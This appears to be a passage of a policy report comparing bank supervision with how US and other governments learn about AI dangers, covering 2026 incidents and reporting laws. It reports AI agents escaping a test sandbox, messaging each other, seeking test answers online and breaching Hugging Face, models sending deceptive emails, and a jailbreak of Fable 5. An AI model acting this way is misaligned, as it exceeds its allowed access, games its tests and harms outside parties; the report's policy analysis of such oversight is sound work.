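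Outside pressure also mostly pushes examiners toward leniency. A bank that thinks its examiners are too harsh can complain to their superiors or to Congress, but outsiders can't see when examiners are too lenient. In 2006 the agencies proposed guidance to restrain lending against commercial property, and members of both parties attacked it at a hearing. More than 500 banks failed in the following years, many of them with large losses on such loans.

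Agencies have tried to limit capture by rotating staff and comparing banks with one another, but both remedies have drawbacks. Rotation, such as under the New York Fed's five-year limit, removes people just as they get to know a bank, and officials need that familiarity in a crisis. The FDIC used to ask the examiner in charge of a large bank to sign up for five years there, but it dropped this requirement because it struggled to fill the posts.

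Cross-bank reviews can also become a reason to wait. In 2022 the supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank seem to have put off a stronger warning because a liquidity review covering several banks was due in 2023. That review found more problems at the bank, but too late to matter.

Tarullo's preferred remedy is an AI model that would use the agencies' confidential information to flag possible weaknesses at each bank. Supervisors would have to investigate each possible weakness and record who decided what to do about it. The model could raise unwelcome subjects that supervisors might avoid to protect their careers. Tarullo acknowledges that this is speculative. The model would not have helped much at Signature, where examiners had already identified the weakness.

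### The changes of 2025 and 2026

While experts were still debating how to make supervision stronger, the agencies began to reduce it. Tarullo describes the main changes up to July 2026:

- **Staffing:** According to an October 2025 news report, the Federal Reserve planned to cut its supervision staff by 30 percent. The OCC was also cutting jobs.
- **Scope:** In October 2025 the FDIC and the OCC proposed a narrower definition of an "unsafe or unsound practice". It would generally cover only conduct likely to cause material harm to a bank's finances. The Federal Reserve did not join the proposal but said that it was following the same approach.
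- **Ratings:** Since November 2025 a large bank can count as "well managed" even if the Federal Reserve rates its governance and controls as deficient.
- **Cross-bank reviews:** A Federal Reserve memo of April 2026 requires specific approval for each one.

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has argued that examiners should pay less attention to processes and documentation and more to serious financial risks. The case of Silicon Valley Bank gives her argument some support. Tarullo concludes from documents the Federal Reserve released that supervisors looked almost entirely at how the bank managed its liquidity and hardly at how much it had. Examiners who issue dozens of findings may also make it harder for a bank, or for their own superiors, to see which are urgent. Tarullo agrees that supervisors have sometimes insisted on a "best practice" that a bank did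 not need.

The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended a less drastic change, guidance that would make supervisors assess both forward-looking risks and financial indicators. Tarullo considers an exclusive focus on material financial risks "badly misguided", because a bank can satisfy every financial rule while its managers take risks that the rules do not measure.

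In August 2022 the Federal Reserve rated Silicon Valley Bank's parent company deficient for governance and controls but satisfactory for capital and liquidity. Under the new approach, as Tarullo describes it, the company would have counted as well managed seven months before the bank failed.

Stricter rules could make up for some of the lost supervision. In March 2026 the agencies proposed requiring more banks to subtract falls in the price of some securities from their regulatory capital. Until 2019 a similar rule applied to banking groups with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. According to the Federal Reserve, the old rule would have covered Silicon Valley Bank's parent company, unless the company had managed its size and foreign business to avoid it. The rule would have reduced the company's reported capital by $1.9 billion at the end of 2022. But it would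 not have counted the bank's more than $15 billion in losses on securities that it planned to hold until they matured.

Tarullo judges that supervision is usually fairly effective but will sometimes fail badly, even under leaders who believe in it. Tarullo does not want to abolish supervision, because rules strict enough to replace it would sharply reduce lending or push lending into less regulated firms.

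### The next weekend decision

If several banks faced runs next month, officials would still have quarterly Call Reports and more frequent liquidity reports from large banks, so they could draw up a list of exposed banks within hours, as they could in 2023.

With fewer examiners, the agencies would probably find it harder to learn what was happening inside the banks they supervise. In March 2023, examiners' contact with banks let the agencies discover that runs were spreading. A smaller staff can contact fewer banks in a day, and the people making the calls may know less about each bank. Losing examiners would matter most for banks just below the very largest, where the 2023 failures happened and the FDIC already had too few people.

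Under the new approach, officials might also have less reason to doubt a false answer. In 2023 they had reason to distrust Signature's assurances, because examiners had recently questioned its reporting of pledged securities. Examiners might well have questioned that reporting under the new approach too, since the error ran to billions of dollars. But they would have found it harder to justify a finding about unclear decision-making or an untested plan for a cash shortage, the weaknesses that left Signature's managers unable to say how much money they needed.

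The changes may help. Examiners with fewer minor matters to pursue might spend more time on a bank's cash and securities, and officials reading a shorter file might find the important warning sooner. Tarullo notes that outsiders may be unable to judge the changes until a future shock causes unexpected losses.

*Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, could also affect who makes the finding. The Supreme Court struck down the law that stopped the President from removing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. Tarullo expects the same reasoning to apply to the FDIC, though probably not to the Federal Reserve. If he is right, the President could remove FDIC directors who refused to vote for the systemic risk exception. The President can already remove the Treasury Secretary at will, so the Federal Reserve's board would be the only independent check left.

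## What information did the US government have in the urgent AI cases of 2026?

In March 2023, bank regulators had quarterly reports and examiners who already knew the banks. The US government had nothing comparable for AI developers when three urgent cases arose in 2026. In June, the government forced two new models offline. In July, one developer's models broke into another company's systems during a test. In December, two developers disclosed that they had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet.

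The urgent AI cases of 2026 show what officials knew at the time, who had told them, and whether they could check it, although none of the cases involved a formal emergency certification. In June the Commerce Department used export controls, a power written for other purposes. In July no government body is known to have made any finding, and in December the agencies issued advice.

### A warning on Thursday, a shutdown on Friday

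Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. Fable 5 was the general-use version of Mythos 5, with added safeguards to stop people from using it for cyberattacks.

The government already knew a fair amount about both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had tested Fable's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organizations for a total of thousands of hours in the weeks before the launch. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government about the release date several times and that officials had not objected.

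Officials also knew who was using Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration had approved 111 organizations for access. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked, but the episode damaged trust. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

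The warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and had told Anthropic. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day. Jassy also said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading model, not only Anthropic's. According to Axios, at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

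By Friday afternoon the government had given Anthropic 90 minutes to act. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. The company could not verify its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone by about 10 p.m.

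The process took about a day and needed far fewer signatures than the systemic risk exception. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments would have had a say in an ordinary license application. Commerce instead used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has often sent such letters to chip exporters about particular customers, but had never used one this broadly.

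### Two accounts of 12 June

Much of what is known about that Friday comes from unnamed people on one side or the other. The government's version below draws on Kessler's testimony, officials who spoke to reporters, and a public post by the White House adviser David Sacks. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) summarizes that post. Anthropic's version comes from its statement and people close to the company.

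| Point in dispute | The government's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Warning to the company | Officials spent hours asking Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused | A call at 1 p.m. gave it 90 minutes; nobody had raised a national security threat before |
| Seriousness of the jailbreak | It unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities | It was narrow and exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find |
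| Evidence | The department's own evaluation of the risks, not "a phone call" | The letter gave no specifics, and the government offered only verbal evidence |
| Chinese use of the jailbreak | Officials reportedly suspected a Chinese-linked group | The White House never mentioned this to the company |
| Cause of the shutdown | Anthropic was overconfident and did not take the problem seriously | A misunderstanding |

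The two accounts of the warning may describe different calls on the same day, but the dispute over evidence matters more here. When a member of Congress asked Kessler whether the export bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*, a US official said the government ran its own tests once it was clear the issue needed attention. Neither statement shows that a government tester had reproduced the jailbreak before the letter went out.

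Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic on how serious the jailbreak was. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Anthropic had given her the report, but other cybersecurity experts later wrote to the administration that competing models had the same issue.

### What could earlier information have changed?

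A comparison between models would have been the most useful information for officials. If several models already on the market could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable to do, removing Fable would achieve little. A government with recent results for every leading model on the same tasks could have checked Anthropic's claim on Friday morning. Bank supervisors get this kind of knowledge from horizontal reviews. Like those reviews, a comparison of models would have been hard to produce from scratch in a day.

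The comparison might still not have changed anyone's mind. An administration official told Axios that other models did not count as national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos set. On that view, weaker models' ability to do the same easy tasks is not reassuring, because the jailbreak might unlock other capabilities in a stronger model. Officials would have needed to know whether the jailbreak also worked on harder tasks. Anthropic said it had been shown no example of an attacker getting help that only Mythos could provide, but a company in that position would be expected to say so, and officials had no independent result to check the claim against.

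The jailbreak may have prompted the order without being the underlying reason for it. If the NSA already wanted controls because it distrusted Anthropic's list of users, better information about the jailbreak would not have addressed its concern. The administration had also been fighting with Anthropic for months over military use of its models, though Sacks denied that this dispute played any part.

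The scope of the order is a clearer case. Officials who knew that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality would have known that a rule about foreigners would shut out Americans too. They may have known this. According to Axios, Amodei called Lutnick that night after realizing that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Officials could have written a narrower order, since they already had a list of organizations they trusted with Mythos. Lutnick did something similar two weeks later, in a letter of 26 June that let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again (quoted in Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

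Preparation would probably have helped most with the time it took to undo the order. Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, 14 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. The company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem. CAISI and the NSA tested its changes and said that they were not good enough, so Anthropic made more. The heads of several agencies then approved the result one by one. The government withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and the models returned the next day. (S&P Global describes the outcome as a partial reversal.)

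At the start of those 18 days, the two sides had no agreed way to tell whether a jailbreak was serious or whether a repair was sufficient. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think is impossible for any current model. Anthropic had said when it released Fable that people would find narrow jailbreaks and would probably find a general one eventually. By 18 June, according to a Politico report that Herrera and Nolan cite, the two sides were discussing a joint framework to judge future jailbreaks. If they had agreed on one in May, CAISI could have started testing repairs against it on the first weekend. The dispute would still have taken some time to resolve, because sources also blamed personality clashes and poor communication.

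The order may also have made companies less willing to share information. Anthropic had given the government early notice, test access and a list of customers before officials shut its models down. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, warned that the order could discourage developers from being open with the government. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has tools to use against those that do not follow the voluntary review process in the President's June executive order.

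### The Hugging Face incident

In June the government at least knew which model it was worried about. For several days in July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell which company's system was behind an attack, and OpenAI did not know it was responsible.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, which can take actions on a computer by themselves, and switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they got out and looked for the answers to their test on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems.

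The following timeline comes mainly from OpenAI's 26 August technical report and from Hugging Face's 16 July disclosure, as described in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | What others knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | No known notice |
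| 27 June | An alert led responders to a cybersecurity test; on-call staff advised that it need not stop | No known notice |
| 5–7 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service; the company took it offline, then resumed testing | The service's maker learned of one flaw on 6 July |
| 11–13 July | Nobody had noticed the intrusion into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and contained it by 16 July |
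| 16 July | OpenAI did not connect Hugging Face's disclosure with its own tests | Hugging Face announced an attack by an autonomous agent and said it had told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data was safe | – |
| 19 July | A new alert showed unusual activity in the test environment | – |
| 20 July | Responders linked the activity to the Hugging Face attack | Hugging Face learned who was responsible |
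| 21 July | OpenAI announced its part in the incident | The public learned of it |

OpenAI identified its own agents about a day after the alert of 19 July. That was nine days after the intrusion began and four days after Hugging Face announced it. It was also about eight weeks after the first observation in late May.

The two companies traced the attack quickly once they compared evidence. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because it knew an attacker had taken them. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The programmer Willison notes that before this exchange, Hugging Face had described the model behind the attack as "still not known".

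### When did the government find out?

The first known report to any authority came from the victim, Hugging Face, which had told law enforcement by 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed what its agent had done only after the FBI had been notified. So the FBI may have heard about the attack before OpenAI did, though without knowing whose model was responsible.

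It is less clear when, if ever, OpenAI told the government anything. On 23 July The National (2026) could not establish whether the company had informed the White House or any federal agency. The FBI declined to comment, and neither the national cyber director's office nor OpenAI had answered. OpenAI's account of its initial response mentions Hugging Face, the maker of the compromised software, a security contractor and outside researchers, but no government agency, though the company may have told one privately.

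Even with emergency powers on 16 July, the government could not have ordered the model suspended, because such an order has to name the model and officials did not know whose it was. As far as they knew, a foreign government, a criminal group or any company with a capable agent could have been responsible. If the FBI or another agency had kept a security contact at each leading developer, it could have asked all of them that afternoon whether any of their agents had interacted with Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff would then have had a reason to check three days before their next alert. Nobody can know whether they would have found anything, but bank examiners used the same kind of standing access in March 2023 to find out which banks were losing deposits.

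Regular reports would probably have helped less, because OpenAI's own leaders lacked the crucial information. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the team that had seen the agents exchanging messages in May did not get this across to the people who handled the compromise on 5 July. If those leaders had reported to the government on 6 July, they would have described a contained security problem in good faith. An examiner who talked to several teams might have connected the two events, but might also have missed their importance, as examiners at Silicon Valley Bank missed the risk in facts they had.

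OpenAI says that the model mostly responsible was an internal research model that it never meant to release and that only a few employees used. A review tied to new releases would have missed this model.

Officials who asked OpenAI what had happened would also have received different answers in different weeks. The first announcement by OpenAI (2026) covered the company's own network and Hugging Face. A week later the company added that the agents had used accounts on four other services during the incident. The warnings from May and June came out in the August report, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treated them as the main news. On 28 July the company said it had deactivated the research model, but according to the technical report, it shut down another version from the same model family on 29 July, which it had overlooked. There is no sign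 that OpenAI was hiding any of this. A company that is still investigating cannot reliably answer every question in the first few days, including whether the system is now contained.

The agents also moved faster than any of the procedures in this history. They went from initial access to one machine to administrator-level access across several Hugging Face systems in under 13 hours. The intrusion was over before anyone outside Hugging Face knew about it, so a certification within days could only have prevented a second attack. It is doubtful that officials could have justified a certification, because neither company reported harm anywhere near the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a catastrophic risk, and officials would have had to base their case on what the agents might do next.

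### The cryptography warning

In December the developers told the government first. On Saturday, 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models "in recent months", had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not publish the names of the algorithms, their methods or the dates of their discoveries.

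The public had heard about it three days earlier, through two announcements that seemed to conflict. On Wednesday the NSA told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. That same day, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA and two other agencies declared that the discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". Many readers did not know which message to believe, but the two are compatible. The NSA's notice, reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), points out that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, so a future weakness is a reason to hurry now.

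Two days before, Anthropic had published unrelated research on possible weaknesses in the new post-quantum standards themselves, which added to the confusion. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the danger. The price of Bitcoin plunged. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed, that the matter was "a big deal", and that he could not give all the details yet.

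Officials had two advantages here that they had lacked in June and July. First, the government could judge the discovery for itself. The NSA employs specialists in this subject, and they could check the mathematical argument without access to the model that produced it or to the company's staff. In the earlier cases, CAISI needed Anthropic's model to test its repairs, and nobody could have verified that OpenAI's agents were contained without inside access to OpenAI. Second, a response already existed. Standards bodies had finished the replacement cryptography before anyone knew of these weaknesses, so the agencies could tell people to speed up a planned change. Awalt's locked-up drafts saved time in the same way in 1933.

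The discovery has some confirmation from outside the United States. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as telling reporters that the discovery "is new, and that discovery is valid". His agency had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels, and he did not explain how anyone had checked it.

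Independent cryptographers could not check OpenAI's and Anthropic's nonpublic cryptography research. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that NIST, which is responsible for civilian cryptography standards, said very little, and that the experts who knew more were, as he understood it, sworn to secrecy. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, describes increasingly dire speculation in the absence of public information. There were good reasons for secrecy, since a full description might help an attacker, but it also means that outsiders have only the companies' word that they reported promptly. Without the dates of discovery, outsiders cannot tell whether officials took a week or four months to issue their advice.

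Of the three cases, this one gives the most reason to hope that developers will come forward voluntarily, but the companies had little to lose by doing so. The flaws were in other people's mathematics and, in the words of the statement, "have always existed". The discovery also demonstrated how capable the companies' unreleased models were. A developer whose own model has escaped from a test has to report something embarrassing and possibly costly, and it has seen what happened to Anthropic in June.

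### How the cases compare

| | Export controls, June | Hugging Face, July | Cryptography, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the warning | Amazon, an investor in the developer | Hugging Face, the victim | The developers themselves |
| Independent check | None shown before the order; CAISI and the NSA tested repairs afterwards | The two companies' evidence matched; outside reviewers came later | Britain's agency called the discovery valid; no public technical check |
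| Speed | About a day to the order | Nine days from intrusion to attribution | Unknown, because the companies withheld the dates |
| Reversibility | The government lifted the order after 18 days | OpenAI could shut the model down, but not undo the intrusion | Nobody can withdraw a public warning, but the advice was sound anyway |

In every case, the immediate warning came from a company. Whether it reached the right official depended partly on luck, most obviously when Jassy already had a call with the White House scheduled. Bank examiners, by contrast, have a fixed route for reporting their findings to people who can act on them, though those people are sometimes slow.

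The companies that raised the alarm had their own interests. Amazon sells access to AI models and had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it could have gained or lost from raising the alarm. Officials need a way to test such tips, but in the June case the clearest evidence of government testing dates from after the decision.

Officials could reverse the June order, which partly justifies issuing it before they were certain. When the government promises to protect a failed bank's depositors, it cannot take the money back two weeks later, so it should demand better evidence first. Suspending a model is easier to undo, and if Amazon had been right about the danger, waiting a week for tests could have been the worse mistake. But hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable, by Anthropic's count, and a British member of Parliament said that British hospitals had been using it.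 The longer an order takes to lift, the weaker the argument for issuing it on thin evidence. The June order took so long to lift mainly because officials had to work out after the shutdown what they would accept as a repair.

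## What must or may AI developers tell governments today?

In the urgent cases of 2026, US officials mostly depended on what companies chose to tell them. No federal law requires an AI developer to report regularly on the dangers of its models, or to tell anyone when a model gets out of control. Congress has not agreed on a framework, so AI is governed by state laws and general statutes, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) noted in July. Developers do have legal duties to report to California and the European Union (EU), and from 1 January 2027 they will also have to report to New York.

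The table covers the main arrangements. Internal deployment means a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release.

| Arrangement | What the government gets | Trigger | Deadline | Compulsory? | Internal deployment? | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | Access to the model for cyber tests | Developer offers a model it plans to release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No | Only for models awaiting release | NSA and several departments |
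| CAISI agreements | Access to models for testing | Agreement with the developer | None in law | No | Only if the developer agrees | Commerce Department |
| California, SB 53 | Safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports, risk summaries | Release; incident; calendar | At release; 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk; every three months | Yes | Yes, in summaries | Office of Emergency Services |
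| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Safety frameworks, incident reports | Release; incident | At release; 72 hours | Yes | Yes, in frameworks | Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Notice of large models, documentation, incident reports | Training size; request; incident | Two weeks; on request; 2 to 15 days under the code | Act yes, code no | Mostly not, if the model never reaches the market | European Commission's AI Office |
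| UK AI Security Institute | Access to models for testing | Agreement with the developer | None in law | No | Only if the developer agrees | The Institute |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | Training plans, security measures, test results | Training size | Quarterly, under a proposed rule | Yes | Yes | Commerce Department |

### Voluntary access in Washington

The main federal channel is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, officials develop classified benchmarks for a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold. The director of the NSA then decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model crosses that threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model". The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days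 before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this process authorizes a compulsory license or approval for new models.

The benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that had started to evade its developer's control, would not cross the threshold on those grounds. The order also contains no procedure for reporting an incident. Officials may examine a model closely once, shortly before its release, but they have no agreed way to learn what happens to it afterward.

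The White House said in early August that officials had finished the detailed framework on time but would not publish it. According to The Next Web, the benchmarks and the threshold are classified, but the framework itself is not. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from people whom officials briefed. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible. The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most.

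Testing a nearly finished model can show officials what the public is about to get, but by then the developer's own staff may have been using it for months. During the review, the framework would reportedly require the developer to keep the model in a high-security environment and limit its employees' access. That is stricter than anything in the state laws, but it lasts for 30 days at most and applies only to models the developer volunteers.

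Civil society groups have asked the administration to publish the framework, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). Officials can presumably read the document in an emergency, so the secrecy matters less to them than to smaller developers who do not know whether the framework covers them.

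CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, has separate voluntary arrangements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* notes. The first, made with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, gave CAISI access to their major new models before and after release. Testers who already know a model can probably examine a suspected problem sooner than those who have never used it. But a developer can decline a request, and CAISI has reportedly halted its publications, so outsiders can't judge how much it learns.

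The federal government briefly required developers to report to it on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. President Biden imposed the requirement by executive order in October 2023, using the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. Developers had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting this information every quarter. Developers would have had 30 days to answer the department's questions and seven to answer follow-ups. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

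That proposal came closer to bank supervision than anything the federal government has now. Training a model would have triggered it, so a developer could not have avoided it by keeping the model private. Its deadlines were far too long for an emergency, although officials and companies would have had some practice in asking and answering questions.

### Compulsory reports in California and New York

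California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

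This summary is the closest thing now in force to a Call Report for AI, but it is much less useful. Banks all fill in the same form, while each AI developer summarizes its own assessment in its own terms. An official comparing several summaries therefore might not be able to tell which company has the most dangerous model.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days, or alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the law's narrow definition, the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. But if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, the developer must report it even if nobody is hurt, provided that the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a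 materially higher risk of catastrophe.

So a developer whose agents broke out of a test and into another company's computers might not have to report the incident under this part of SB 53. If it did report, the state could share the information with the federal government but would not be required to.

New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely but shortens the main reporting deadline to 72 hours. It creates an office to receive the reports within the Department of Financial Services, which supervised Signature Bank and closed it in 2023. The new office will therefore have colleagues with long experience of examining companies from the inside, but the law does not make them resident examiners at AI developers. Illinois passed its own frontier safety bill in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

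### The EU and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act imposes duties earlier in a model's life. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The developer must also keep technical documentation ready for the Commission's AI Office, evaluate the model, and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

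A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for that phrase. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. A signatory's first report is due within two days if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for certain other serious harms. Signatories also agree to provide a detailed report on each model's risks by the time they release it.

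Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. The AI Office therefore has both a regular supply of information and the power to act on it, a combination no US agency has. But the Act covers models placed on the EU market, so a model that a California company uses only internally would mostly fall outside it. The Act's confidentiality rules would also prevent US officials from getting a developer's information from the Commission just by asking.

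The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute has no legal right to see a model, but developers have voluntarily given it extensive access, including to Fable before its launch. The Institute's tests can reveal problems that a written report would miss. In July 2026, according to Nolan, the Institute found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorized actions, such as sending deceptive emails, against real people and organizations during its cybersecurity tests. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The Institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards, which let it observe this behavior directly but also let the behavior affect outsiders.

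### What the bills in Congress would add

Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described President Trump that week as still opposed to regulation. By late November, no proposal for an emergency shutdown power had become law.

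| Proposal | Last known status | Regular information | Incident deadline | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June | Outside audits at least twice a year | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | None |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | In House committee since June | None | 7 days; sooner if serious harm is imminent | None |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | In House committees since July; sponsors have revised it | Quarterly internal-use summaries; outside assessments at least twice a year | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Commerce, for an imminent catastrophic risk |
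| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House in July | None | 15 days | Homeland Security, after an incident |
| Senate draft | No published text by mid-September | Not settled | Not settled | Government could block a release |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October; Anthropic promised changes | Outside evaluation | Not known | Only by convincing a court |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline only | Not settled | Not settled | "Targeted emergency authority" |

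The Great American AI Act would give the government more information but no emergency power. CAISI would license outside auditors, who would report to it on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. The draft would also write CAISI into law and authorize $100 million a year for it through 2029. Audits would take place at least every six months, or whenever CAISI's director asked for one, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. The auditors would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records.

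In July the same six representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which keeps the outside assessors and adds the emergency orders described earlier. It cuts the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours. It also defines an incident more broadly than California does. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the definition's four triggers, including stolen weights and loss of control, require no harm.

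In a second useful change, the July text would require each emergency order to state what would lead the Secretary of Commerce to lift it and, where a repair is possible, to describe the repair. That would address the problem that prolonged the June shutdown of Fable. The text would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A future administration could not use export controls for that purpose, though it might cite some other reason for using them.

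The FRONTIER Act's main weakness is its timing. The text sets no delay for the emergency power, so the Secretary could presumably issue an order on the day the bill became law. The information would come later:

- **Incident reports:** The Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up a channel for them. Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use would go through a similar channel with the same deadline.
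- **Outside assessments:** The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. The largest developers would then have up to a year from the first suitable license to hire an assessor, who would have to report at least every six months. Even if the first license came on day 180, the first assessment might not arrive until two years after the bill passed.

These are maximum times, and the department and companies could move faster if they were willing. But in an emergency during the first year, the Secretary would have broad powers and little more information than Lutnick had in June.

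The bill could also temporarily leave governments with less information than they get now. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose, audit or report catastrophic risks. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the laws this ban targets. If the ban took effect at once, state reports could stop up to six months before federal ones began, unless courts decided that laws already in force do not impose "new" duties.

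Even when fully in operation, the FRONTIER Act would give assessors, rather than federal officials, direct access to the companies. The Commerce Department could read an assessor's unredacted report and order a new assessment after an incident. But the July text gives the department no subpoena power and no right to walk in and question engineers, as bank examiners can question bank staff. In an emergency, officials would have to rely on an assessor hired and paid by the developer, though the bill requires assessors to prove their independence. The section on who should hold this information discusses that arrangement further.

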